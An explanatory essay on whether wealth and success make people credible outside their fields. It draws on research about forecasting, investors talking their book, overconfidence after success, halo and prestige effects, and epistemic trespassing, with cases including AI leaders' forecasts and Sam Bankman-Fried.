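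These results can both be right, because a yes-or-no score counts a missed deadline as a failure whether the event comes six months late or never. That kind of score suits someone who has to act by a certain date. For someone who wants to know roughly how fast a technology is moving, the size of the delay matters more, and on that measure the AI leaders did well. Musk's self-driving forecasts fail on both measures. Most of them are still wrong if "one year" is stretched to three, as Todd's rule would do.

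The AI leaders' success is also less evidence of expertise than it seems. All these forecasts were about the same technology over the same 18 months. Progress was fast in that period, so anyone who was usually optimistic about AI did well, just as almost everyone who owns shares does well in a rising market. Leaders also see their companies' new models before the public does, which helps them forecast AI but not other subjects. A single period can't show how much of their accuracy came from knowledge and how much from habitual optimism.

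Other forecasters were sometimes accurate too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a survey was close to the actual result on most tests of AI ability. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

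Todd has some stake in the question too, because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. However, he also scores his own forecasts and reports that several predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

### Does having money at stake make a speaker credible?

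The leaders of AI companies own shares in the companies they make forecasts about, and many investors who publicly recommend a share own it too. People often treat this as a reason to believe them. Someone with "skin in the game" will lose money if they are wrong, so they have a reason to think carefully, and having invested suggests that they mean what they say.

This argument is partly right, because buying a share is some evidence that the buyer liked it at the time. But once investors own a share, they also gain if other people buy it. Investors call promoting a share they own "talking your book".

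Patrick Luo, then a doctoral student at Harvard, studied what hedge fund managers did after presenting their best ideas at conferences. He collected nearly 350 recommendations to buy a share and about 40 to bet against one, from nearly 30 conferences between 2008 and 2013. According to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds' Best Ideas?* (2018), managers on average reduced a share's weight in their own portfolios within the first quarter after praising it.

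The shares the managers pitched had already beaten the market, and they often kept rising for months afterwards. But most of the gain came before the pitch, and Luo thinks the later part was probably due to listeners buying the shares. In his view, the managers used the publicity to sell at a profit and make room for better ideas. They may have believed everything they said about the company and still thought it was time to sell.

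Listeners who bought at once could earn about 1% more than the market in two days. If a manager owns $50 million of a company's shares and their speech raises the price by 1%, the holding gains $500,000 whether or not the argument is correct.

Managers' favourite ideas may be nothing special even when they aren't presenting them in public. Researchers from New York University and Epsilon Asset Management examined almost 1,500 hedge funds over 20 years. Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds’ Best Ideas No Better Than the Rest of Their Ideas* reports that the shares in which managers had the most confidence, and more of their funds' money, did no better than their other holdings.

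Company executives have similar incentives. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Dark Side of Investor Conferences* (2021) describes firms whose managers released favourable news before a conference and sold their own shares while the price was high, after which the price fell back over six months. *Save The Date* (Cabrera, Kolokolova and Zhang, 2025) covers over 1,000 analyst and investor days that companies held between 2011 and 2022. When a company released extra news beforehand to build interest, its shares rose more before the event and then fell back. Shares in companies that didn't do this rose after the event, so investors seem to have learned something useful from it.

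Wesley Gray and Andrew Kern found the best evidence in favour of speakers with a stake in a private online network where fund managers share ideas. According to Alpha Architect's *Talking Your Book* (2011), the shares the managers recommended gained 3.61% more than expected over twenty days, and those they recommended betting against lost 4.90%. The managers may have had real information, and may also have been more careful in front of other professionals. But twenty days is too short to rule out that prices moved because members acted on the tips.

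A financial stake in a forecast is most convincing when the speaker can't gain much from persuading the audience. An investor who has promised not to sell for five years has less to gain from a brief rise in the share price. A bet on next year's inflation is even more convincing, because an ordinary investor can't change the inflation rate by talking about it. Without such limits, a listener needs to know what the speaker did with the shares afterwards, which usually comes out too late to help.

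Founders often can't sell quickly, but predicting an early date can help them even if they miss it. A founder who says a product is a year away will find it easier to attract engineers, customers and money than one who says it is ten years away. Musk had a huge stake in Tesla throughout the decade when his self-driving forecasts failed.

The leaders of AI companies also had a lot at stake, and they too were over-optimistic, though only slightly. A financial interest therefore better predicts the direction of a forecast's error than its size. Forecasters with no company to promote were not always more accurate, since the superforecasters in Todd's comparison missed by more than the company leaders did.

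## Does success make people overconfident?

Founders who promise a product sooner than they can deliver it may be trying to raise money, but they may also believe the date they give. Many have been right before when others doubted them, which could have taught them to trust their own judgement too much. If success has this effect, listeners should discount a successful person's certainty even when the skill behind the success is real.

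*Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) distinguishes three meanings of overconfidence. *Overestimation* is thinking that one's ability or chance of success is higher than it is. *Overplacement* is exaggerating one's rank among other people, and *overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. An investor who correctly expects shares to gain 5% a year on average, but is almost certain that next year's gain will be between 3% and 7%, is overprecise without being an optimist.

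### How a trader could learn to be overconfident

*Learning to be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001) presents a mathematical model of a trader who doesn't know at first how good he is. He judges his ability from his successes and failures, but takes too much credit for the successes, a habit known as *self-attribution bias*, so he comes to think he is better than he is.

Suppose a trader is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and that skilled traders get 75% of their calls right while unskilled ones get 50%. A skilled trader is then 1.5 times as likely as an unskilled one to make a correct call and half as likely to make a wrong one, so an unbiased learner multiplies the odds that he is skilled by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each loss. A biased learner treats losses the same way but multiplies the odds by 1.8 after each win. The table shows the probability each would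 assign to being skilled.

| Results so far | Unbiased learner | Biased learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 3 wins, 1 loss | 63% | 74% |
| 6 wins, 4 losses | 42% | 68% |
| 11 wins, 9 losses | 14% | 56% |
| 25 wins, 25 losses | 0.1% | 7% |

After ten calls, the unbiased learner thinks he is probably unskilled and the biased one thinks he is probably skilled, although they have seen the same results. Blaming losses on bad luck would have much the same effect. If the biased learner gave wins the correct weight but multiplied the odds that he is skilled by 0.6 instead of 0.5 after each loss, he would still see a 7% chance that he is skilled after 25 wins and 25 losses.

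The trader in Gervais and Odean's model tends to become more overconfident early in his career, then judges his ability better as he gains experience. The biased learner in the table does too, but only because his bias is mild. If he multiplied the odds by 2.1 after each win, he would be 77% sure of his skill after winning half of 50 calls, and continuing to win half his calls would make him more sure.

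Experience here means the number of results, not years, so a seventy-year-old who got rich from one company or three big property deals is still near the top of the table.

### An experiment with gains and losses

Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) later found, in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, that people can become overconfident without giving themselves too much credit for each win. Investors are quicker to sell shares that have risen than shares that have fallen, so an investor who judges himself by the shares he has sold will remember mostly wins, even if the shares he still owns have done badly.

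The researchers tested this on 301 people, who each picked 18 shares over two rounds of an investment game. Some shares were more likely to rise than others, and players could look at recent price changes for clues. A computer sold eight of each player's shares. Whenever it could, it sold shares that had gained value for one randomly chosen group and shares that had lost value for the other. Players in the first group therefore had an average of 7.7 shares sold at a gain, compared with 1.0 in the second. Both groups could see how all their shares were doing, and they made almost the same total profit and picked almost the same number of good shares.

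The players then estimated their chance of finishing in the top half of a group of ten if they played again. Players whose winning shares the computer had sold estimated 59% on average, and the others estimated 47%. The correct average is 50%. The first group also thought they had picked 7.8 good shares on average, but they had picked 5.8.

Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because the computer assigned people to the groups at random and the groups were equally skilled. In a second experiment, with 602 people, those who had their winning shares sold by the computer went on to buy more risky shares. They were also 13.1% more likely to buy more of them than would maximise their expected profit.

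The effect was much smaller among real investors. Gödker and colleagues surveyed customers of a Dutch bank and matched 1,479 of them to their trading records. Investors ranked themselves about 0.4 percentile points higher for each extra share they sold at a gain rather than a loss, after allowing for their actual rank. On average, these customers thought they had done better than 55.7% of the bank's investors, close to the actual figure of 54.7%, although selling winners may have made some of them too confident.

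### Forecasters after a good run

If success makes professionals overconfident, their work might get worse after a good run. Hilary and Menzly (2006), in *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, tested this on analysts who forecast company profits. When analysts had been more accurate than the median analyst over the previous four quarters, their next forecast tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus of other analysts. Hilary and Menzly think a short run of success made these analysts rely too much on their own opinions.

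Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. Suppose an analyst happens to stay close to the consensus in a year when the consensus is right. She will look unusually accurate that year. When she returns to her normal habits, she will be further from the consensus and less accurate, even though she is no more confident than before.

Hilary and Menzly dealt with this by adjusting for each analyst's usual accuracy on each company. This makes the comparison much better, but it can bias the result when an analyst has made only a few forecasts. Suppose someone makes four forecasts, two good and two bad, in random order. After a good forecast, two of the other three are bad, so the next one has a two-thirds chance of being bad. Success seems to make this person less accurate, even though the order is random. The bias shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, and Hilary and Menzly report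 that their result holds under several estimation methods. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, but forecast accuracy is only an indirect measure of analysts' confidence in themselves.

Company managers show the same pattern when they forecast their own firms' profits. HKUST (2012) describes a study by Hilary and Charles Hsu of 5,768 such forecasts from 1994 to 2007. Managers who had made a series of accurate forecasts were more likely to make a less accurate one next. Hilary and Hsu argue that these managers gave too much weight to their private information and too little to share prices and analysts' forecasts. Here too, regression to the mean could explain the result.

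### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Researchers can measure confidence directly by asking people for a range as well as a forecast. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey did this in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), using quarterly surveys of American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, from 2001 to 2011. The executives predicted the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time.

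The market's return fell within the executives' predicted range only 36% of the time. Their average range went from a loss of 2.7% to a gain of 11.8%, while the middle 80% of yearly returns since 1950 went from a loss of 13.4% to a gain of 28.8%. The executives could have looked up the historical figures, and their forecasts did not predict the market.

The survey collected over 13,000 forecasts, but everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so there were only 40 outcomes, many of them for overlapping periods. The decade also included the financial crisis, but the crisis can't account for most of the gap, because even in the calm market between 2003 and 2006, the ranges contained the outcome only 59% of the time. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) added surveys up to 2017 and found that the newer ranges did even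 worse, containing the outcome 24% of the time.

Regression to the mean is not a problem for this finding, because the researchers didn't choose the executives for an earlier run of good forecasts. But for the same reason, the finding can't show that success made them overconfident. Overconfident people may be more likely to reach the top. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and are either promoted or fired, while more cautious managers end up in the middle. Surviving companies would then have overconfident leaders even if success didn't affect anyone's confidence.

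Two details in the survey are also weak evidence against the idea that success makes people overconfident. The executives did not give narrower ranges after the market had done well, though they may not have thought of a rising market as their own achievement. Those at larger companies were also slightly better calibrated than those at smaller ones, with outcomes falling within their ranges 38% of the time, compared with 34%. However, Ben-David and colleagues cite a German study by Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, which found that stock market forecasters became more overconfident after successful forecasts.

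Finance chiefs seem to learn from missed forecasts, but not nearly enough. Boutros and colleagues followed executives who answered the survey more than once. Those whose range had missed the outcome made their next one about 2 percentage points wider, when it needed to be almost 30 points wider to match the historical spread. Even some of this small change may be regression to the mean, because the executives who missed had given unusually narrow ranges to begin with. Executives widened their range by 3 points after the first miss, but by the ninth they no longer widened it at all. Unlike Gervais and Odean's trader, who eventually learns how good he is, these executives remained far too sure of their forecasts after years of practice.

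### Chief executives who win awards

Researchers can also look for a change after success by studying people who win awards. In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) compiled a list of American chief executives who won national awards between 1975 and 2002, such as a place on Business Week's list of best managers. Winners had usually just had some very good years, so their companies would probably have done less well afterwards even without the award.

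To allow for this, Malmendier and Tate estimated each executive's chance of winning from factors such as company size, past share returns and time in the job. They then matched each winner with an executive who had nearly the same chance but did not win. If the winners' later decline was only regression to the mean, these non-winners should have declined just as much.

Over the next three years, the winners' shares did 15% to 26% worse than the near-winners', depending on the method. The size of the gap is uncertain, and *The Superstar CEO Curse* in MIT Sloan Management Review puts it at only about 4% a year.

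The evidence from profits is weaker. Return on assets (profit before interest, divided by the company's assets) fell by about 4 percentage points at the winners' companies and by a little less than half as much at the near-winners' companies, so regression to the mean could explain nearly half of the winners' fall. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, though Malmendier and Tate think their sample was too small to detect one. They did find a significant difference between the winners and all other executives, but that comparison doesn't control for regression to the mean, as the matching was meant to do.

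Executives also wrote more books and joined more outside boards as they won more awards. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, an award doubled the odds of writing a book. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the extra books, but publishers might be keener to sign award winners. The winners also had better golf handicaps than other executives, which suggests they spent more time on the course.

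Malmendier and Tate did not measure how confident the executives were. They think awards gave executives more power, which some used to get higher pay and spend more time on outside activities. Pay rose while performance fell only at companies where shareholders had little control over management. If awards also made executives overconfident, boards at other companies may have stopped them from acting on it. But the results would look much the same if the winners had already wanted to write books and play golf, and were able to do so once they had won an award.

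### Confidence about other subjects

None of these studies shows that success in business makes people more confident about medicine or foreign policy. The players in the investment game judged how well they would do at the same game, and the analysts and managers went on forecasting company profits. The search for books by award-winning chief executives covered mainly business and economics, so it might have missed their books on other subjects.

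The closest evidence comes from a survey in which Ben-David and colleagues asked 331 of the finance chiefs for a range of likely returns on their own companies' investments, as well as for the stock market. Those who gave narrow ranges for the market tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects too. Overprecision therefore seems to carry over from one question to another, but both questions were about financial returns. The executives may also have always been overprecise, in which case their success did not cause it.

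Malmendier and Tate mention a popular belief about scientists that is much closer to Munger's joke. The economist Paul Samuelson, who won a Nobel Prize himself, described the "vulgar view" that winners go on to waste their time "preaching to the world on ethics and futurology, politics and philosophy". It would be hard to test this stereotype by counting speeches, because a prize brings invitations to speak, and a winner could end up talking about many more subjects without feeling any surer about them than before.

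An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could give randomly chosen people a run of gains in an investment game, as Gödker and colleagues did, and then ask everyone for 80% ranges on questions about history or medicine. If the people with gains gave narrower ranges than the others, and those ranges contained the right answer less often, success in one field would have made them overconfident in another. It is reasonable to suspect that success can make people too sure of themselves in their own field, but without such evidence, how far this spreads to unrelated subjects is mostly a guess.

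## Why do audiences treat rich people as authorities?

A successful person's overconfidence does little harm unless other people listen. Adam Smith thought people naturally tend to admire the rich, and two ideas from later researchers may help explain why people also believe what the rich say. One is the *halo effect*, the error of letting a good impression of one trait raise one's judgement of unrelated ones. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers who thought highly of a man's physique also tended to rate his intelligence and character highly.

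The other explanation is *prestige-biased learning*, the habit of learning from people whom others respect, which is usually a sensible shortcut. People should drop this shortcut when they have better evidence, whereas a halo effect may persist even when they know it is misleading.

### Richer-looking clothes

Psychologists at Princeton and New York University tested whether small signs of wealth make people look more competent. In nine experiments, they showed viewers photographs of men's faces above clothes that other people had rated as looking richer or poorer. They used only men's faces because people judge the competence of men and women differently, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2019). The clothes differed so little that nobody who described them called them notably rich or poor. But when 24 students rated the faces for competence from 1 to 9, the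 same faces scored an average of 1.84 points higher with the richer clothes.

The researchers then tried to remove the effect. They told viewers to ignore the clothes, replaced suits and ties with casual shirts, and told one group that all the men worked in sales and earned around $80,000 a year. The richer clothes still raised the ratings every time. The largest experiment, which had 200 viewers, combined several of these precautions, and there the increase was only 0.44 points. A $100 prize for the most accurate viewer made no noticeable difference. In the last experiment, viewers chose between two faces that earlier viewers had rated equally competent. They picked the one with richer clothes 69% of the time, and warning them about the clothes didn't help.

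This looks like a halo effect, since viewers couldn't ignore the clothes even when they had good reason to. But they had only a photograph, and someone who hears a speaker for an hour has much more to go on. On the other hand, a billion dollars is a far stronger sign of success than a slightly nicer shirt. If people can't ignore such signs, it may be easier to avoid seeing them, for example by reading an argument before finding out who made it.

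### A shortcut that usually works

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out the theory of prestige-biased learning in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They argue that natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. Learners needed to spend time near these people, so they also evolved a tendency to flatter and defer to them. Learners in effect trade this deference for the chance to learn, whereas people submit to a bully out of fear.

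It can be hard to tell who is worth copying. A good hunter of large, scattered animals may come home with nothing for days, so a beginner would have to watch many hunts to judge his skill. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) describes quicker methods. The beginner can look at a hunter's age, appearance or possessions, or find out whom everyone else is watching and copying.

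A beginner may also not know which of the hunter's habits matter. His success could come from his arrows, the hour he sets out or the way he reads tracks, so it makes sense to copy all of them if copying the useless ones takes little effort. Someone who copies a rich investor's reading habits, breakfast and opinions on foreign policy may be following the same rule.

Henrich and Gil-White were not entirely consistent about whether prestige extends beyond a person's own field. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that in one passage Henrich and Gil-White treat prestige as limited to one field, but in another they write that prestigious people have influence beyond their expertise.

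The shortcut works only if people with prestige also tend to be skilled, and the evidence for this is mixed. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with better reputations as hunters did better in tests of archery, strength with a bow and knowledge of animal calls. Researchers also asked the Tsimane, who live in the Bolivian Amazon, to list the important men in their village. But the men they named for their personal qualities didn't know significantly more about medicinal plants. Most of the nominations went to men with official positions, so the question may have measured power more than prestige.

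Another study found that the Tsimane respected good hunters but gave them no extra influence in village disputes, where schooling and fluent Spanish counted for more. Ideally, people would treat a rich investor in roughly the same way, respecting his investing but giving him no special say on other matters.

Experiments also suggest that people can be selective about whom they learn from. *Prestige-biased cultural learning* describes a test in which three- and four-year-olds saw bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. The odds of the children learning from the watched adult were more than twice as high, but the effect seemed to depend on the type of task. In an online quiz, 397 players could copy one another's answers, and they overwhelmingly preferred to copy people with a reputation on the same topic rather than a different one.

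Unlike the quiz players, who could see which topic a reputation came from, someone watching a billionaire on television may know only that he is successful and that other people are listening to him.

### Mistaking agreement for ability

People can also misjudge ability when they have seen direct evidence of it. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps". The answers were random, so there was nothing to learn. The participants also gave their opinions on political statements. After each answer, they saw a response that they thought came from another participant but that came from one of four computer programs.

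Two programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. In each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other got 50% right, no better than guessing. Participants rated each program's skill with shapes from 0 to 100, then classified new shapes, choosing each time which of two programs to consult. The researchers ran the experiment twice.

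| Program | Rated skill, first experiment | Rated skill, second experiment | Share of choices, first experiment | Share of choices, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on politics, 80% right on shapes | 75 | 72 | 33% | 33% |
| Agrees on politics, 50% right on shapes | 69 | 67 | 30% | 27% |
| Disagrees on politics, 80% right on shapes | 63 | 62 | 24% | 23% |
| Disagrees on politics, 50% right on shapes | 56 | 58 | 13% | 18% |

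In both experiments, participants gave a higher rating to the program that shared their politics but guessed at shapes than to the accurate program that disagreed with them. They also consulted the guessing program more often, though in the second experiment that difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy still mattered, since participants rated the more accurate of two programs higher when both had the same politics.

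Participants saw each program classify only 20 shapes before rating it, so the accurate ones got about 16 right and the ones that guessed got about 10. Those scores are hard to keep track of across four programs, and participants may have relied partly on a general impression of each one. The researchers also dropped anyone who couldn't say which programs were more like them, which removed over a third of the people in each experiment. The effect might be weaker among people who pay less attention to politics.

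Marks and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people watched others evaluate financial assets. Participants gave them plenty of credit for correct judgements they themselves agreed with, but hardly any for correct judgements they disagreed with. An investor could therefore seem wise to people who share his views, even if his record is no better than anyone else's.

None of the four programs was politically neutral, so the results can't show whether agreement raised the ratings or disagreement lowered them. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) found evidence for the second explanation. When a social policy was added to a political message, people who disagreed with the policy became more likely to reject the message's economic content too. People who agreed with the policy did not become more likely to accept that content. Both studies concern politics, so they don't show how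 much wealth affects trust, but they suggest that a rich person with unpopular politics could lose some authority even on finance.

### Paying for coin-flip predictions

Audiences usually see an investor's run of successes but not how it came about. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) created a similar situation in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, in which 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer flipped each time. Each student had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. Students could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before the flip, or open it afterwards for free.

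Powdthavee and Riyanto could not predict the flips. They divided the predictions so that about half the students got a correct one each time, and after four flips 23 students had seen four correct predictions in a row. This works like the fraud with the football letters. The magician Derren Brown used the same method on British television in 2008 to give one person a series of winning horses.

The researchers excluded 55 students who had bought the first prediction before seeing any results. Among the rest, about 9% of those whose first prediction was correct paid for the second. After four correct predictions, 43% paid for the fifth. That last figure is based on at most 23 people, but the share of buyers rose with each correct prediction. Only about 1% to 4% of students with mixed results paid. Most buyers then bet in line with the prediction.

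Paying for a prediction may have been reasonable. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1% chance that the experimenters have a trick for predicting every flip. Four correct predictions are 16 times as likely with such a trick as by luck, so she should raise her estimate to about 14%. A correct bet doubled the stake, so the fifth prediction would be worth 10 tokens to her if she planned to bet more than about 72 tokens on it.

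A later experiment suggests that the effect arises partly because people don't know how the predictions were made. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the test with 750 students and showed some of them beforehand how the predictions would be divided. Those students were significantly less willing to pay after a streak of correct predictions. But when the payment was a donation to charity, a streak made students more likely to give, even if they knew how the predictions worked. The researchers think some students may have hoped that a good deed would keep their luck going.

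An investor's audience seldom gets such a complete explanation, and private investors often mistake risk-taking for skill even when they have the figures.

### Confidence and media attention

Confidence can also win people respect they haven't earned. According to *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy found in 2012 that highly confident people gained higher status whether or not their ability justified it. However, in the situations studied, others were unlikely to discover their real ability.

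A businessman's colleagues will eventually find out how well he runs a company, but when he talks about foreign policy on television, few viewers will go back to check what he said. Even on StockTwits, where users could check advice against share prices, the most skilled advisers had fewer followers than the others.

Media attention adds to a speaker's authority because people treat attention as a sign of prestige, much as the children did. An editor may publish a column by a billionaire only because the billionaire's name will attract readers. Those readers may take the column as a sign that well-informed people respect his opinion, and other editors may invite him to write more.

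Daniel Drezner, academic dean of the Fletcher School at Tufts University, calls the market for public commentary the "Ideas Industry", also the title of his book on the subject. In *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI* (2026), he compares how people treated two commentators who used AI on newspaper columns in August 2026.

The first was Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor who criticised American tariffs in the Financial Times, drawing on more than 20 years of his own research. The newspaper later added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft of the column, which broke the newspaper's rules. One critic called the column the worst "AI slop" he had seen in a major publication, and another academic complained that it would be harder to get students to write well.

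Soon afterwards, the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the Wall Street Journal for intervening in the market for long-term government debt. In *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*, Peck (2026) reports that Druckenmiller told a journalist that "of course" he had used AI to help draft the column, and compared it to using a calculator. Many financial commentators overlooked this or praised it. A former Federal Reserve economist joked that Druckenmiller hadn't even wasted his own time explaining why Bessent was wrong.

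Druckenmiller's wealth may have helped him, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The Financial Times bans AI in the writing process, while the Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, accepts that contributors will use it, so only Hausmann had broken his paper's rules. The Journal's newsroom has a different policy. People may also expect Hausmann, as a professor, to set an example for students. Druckenmiller had once been Bessent's mentor, which made his attack newsworthy however he wrote it. Still, by the papers' accounts, Hausmann's use of AI was if anything milder, since he used it to shorten a draft.

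Gigot's explanation suggests one way status could have mattered. He said the question was whether a column reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had "the standing and credibility to make it". He also mentioned the paper's long relationship with Druckenmiller. Hausmann would probably have passed that test too. But an unknown writer with an equally good argument might not, and a famous investor might pass it too easily on a subject he knew little about. Druckenmiller was writing about financial markets, so his column is not an example of the Shoe Button Complex.

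### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and was worth over $20 billion on paper before he turned 30. In August 2022, Fortune put him on its cover and asked whether he was the next Warren Buffett. He testified to Congress about regulating cryptocurrencies, and interviewers asked for his views on politics, pandemics and how to do the most good with money.

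In September 2022, Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that had invested in FTX, published an admiring profile of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The profile described how much his pitch had impressed the firm's partners, and treated the fact that he had been playing a video game during the call as an amusing detail. The same behaviour from an unsuccessful founder would probably have seemed rude.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Sequoia took the profile off its website. John Ray, who took over FTX to manage its bankruptcy, told the court he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Critics asked why so many professional investors had trusted Bankman-Fried without insisting on better controls.

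Sequoia told its own investors that it had researched FTX thoroughly and that taking risks was part of its business. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because fraudsters hide what they are doing, and one bad result doesn't prove that a decision was bad. Other people who had trusted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, could say that they had little chance of spotting a fraud that professional investors had missed.

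If a charity trusts a founder because a famous venture firm has backed him, and a journalist trusts him because of the firm and the charity, the charity's and the journalist's trust adds little evidence beyond the firm's backing.

The collapse could also cause the opposite error, of dismissing Bankman-Fried's arguments because he had lost his fortune. The fraud was a good reason to doubt his honesty, but neither making the money nor losing it affected the quality of his arguments about pandemics. Much of the fortune was his stake in FTX and tokens tied to it, which were valuable only while people trusted the company. So his wealth partly reflected the trust people already had in him, and they then took it as a reason to trust him more.

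## Does skill in one field carry over to another?

Warren Buffett's record is good evidence that he was skilled at choosing companies. Whether the same skill would help with a question about a war or an epidemic depends on whether anyone can become good at answering such questions, and on how much answering them has in common with choosing companies.

### Where experience produces good judgement

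The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about experts. Klein had studied the commanders of fire crews, who usually thought of only one plan and found that it worked. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure how each would turn out, even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert has had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

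Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although they couldn't at first explain how. Poker players can meet them too, because they can learn what makes a bet good, even if good bets often lose.

Publicly known signs can't reliably show that a share is about to rise, because buyers would already have pushed up its price. Skill can fail to carry over even between two questions about the same company. Kahneman and Klein say that a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. They call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is normal in most professions.

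Kahneman and Klein accept that even a very unpredictable environment may contain weak regularities, and that a formula can exploit them because it applies the same rule every time, while people are inconsistent. This fits Buffett's long record rather well, since a few rules about cheap, safe and profitable companies account for much of his return, but those rules don't help in judging a treaty or a virus.

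Kahneman and Klein don't discuss founders, but their conditions suggest that founders should be better at some business questions than others. The owner of an online shop can change a price on Monday and see by Friday what happened to sales, and she may do this hundreds of times. But it takes years to find out whether starting the company was a good idea, and few people start more than two or three. Her intuition about customers therefore deserves more trust than her intuition about which industry will boom next.

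Feedback can also mislead when a prediction helps cause the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. A famous venture capitalist may get similarly misleading feedback if a startup succeeds partly because engineers and customers trust her decision to back it.

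In foreign policy, the value of expertise depends largely on how far ahead someone is asked to predict. In Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein, who cite the study, think such forecasting is impossible, and ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. A billionaire's forecast of world politics in 2045 may therefore be no worse than a diplomat's, but only because both are unreliable. The diplomat is still the better person to ask what a treaty requires or how a government reacted to the last round of sanctions.

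Epidemics are somewhere in between. Flu comes back every winter, so specialists can learn how it spreads, but a new virus has no such history. During an outbreak, daily case counts quickly show whether last week's forecast was accurate, but people may disagree for years about whether closing the schools was worth it.

### What trespassers lack

Like the craftsmen Socrates questioned, Linus Pauling had real skill but made claims that went beyond it. He won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat other diseases. When medical researchers tested this and found no such benefit, he accused them of fraud and careless science. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses him as a leading example. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to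 interpret that evidence. Trespassers lack the evidence, the skill or both, but pass judgement anyway.

The boundary is often harder to see than it was in Pauling's case, because many questions need evidence from several fields. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized" questions. Someone who knows that a question is hybridized, and that they have mastered only one of the fields, has reason to be less confident in their answer.

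Ballantyne considers three excuses for staying confident. A trespasser may say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this for astrology, but people easily dismiss fields they have never studied. A trespasser may also believe that the evidence from their own field settles the matter, but if it did, it would be odd for the specialists to still be arguing. The third excuse is that skills carry over from one field to another. Ballantyne expects this excuse to be among the most common, and he turns to psychologists' experiments on whether skills do carry over.

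In one experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target. The experimenters had taught some of them how light bends when it enters water. When the target was at a new depth, the boys who had been taught this needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. What they had learned carried over because the new task worked the same way as the old one. People often miss less obvious similarities. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare, although both had the same underlying solution.

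People also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. Researchers told schoolchildren that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One boy correctly added the two numbers to get 36, and explained that this was "the kind of thing you do in problems like this". An investor who judges a public hospital by its return on capital may be making the same mistake.

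General skill at weighing evidence carries over to some extent. When researchers asked people to explain events at the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents, historians of other periods and places did better than school pupils but worse than specialists in American history. The non-specialists were still working on history, and people who move further from their own field usually know less of the background. Looking for other explanations is good practice in any subject, but a person who knows little about a disease will not be able to think of many.

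### Why they don't notice

Ballantyne explains this with the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend to overrate their knowledge of it. Judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one, so people who lack that knowledge can't see what is wrong with their answers.

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, objects that this effect is largely regression to the mean. Some of the people with the lowest scores on a test were unlucky that day, so their estimates of their own ability will look too high compared with their scores, even if the estimates are reasonable. Kahneman and Klein offer an explanation that avoids this problem. A mistaken intuition feels just like a correct one, and outside their own field people seldom get the feedback that would teach them the difference.

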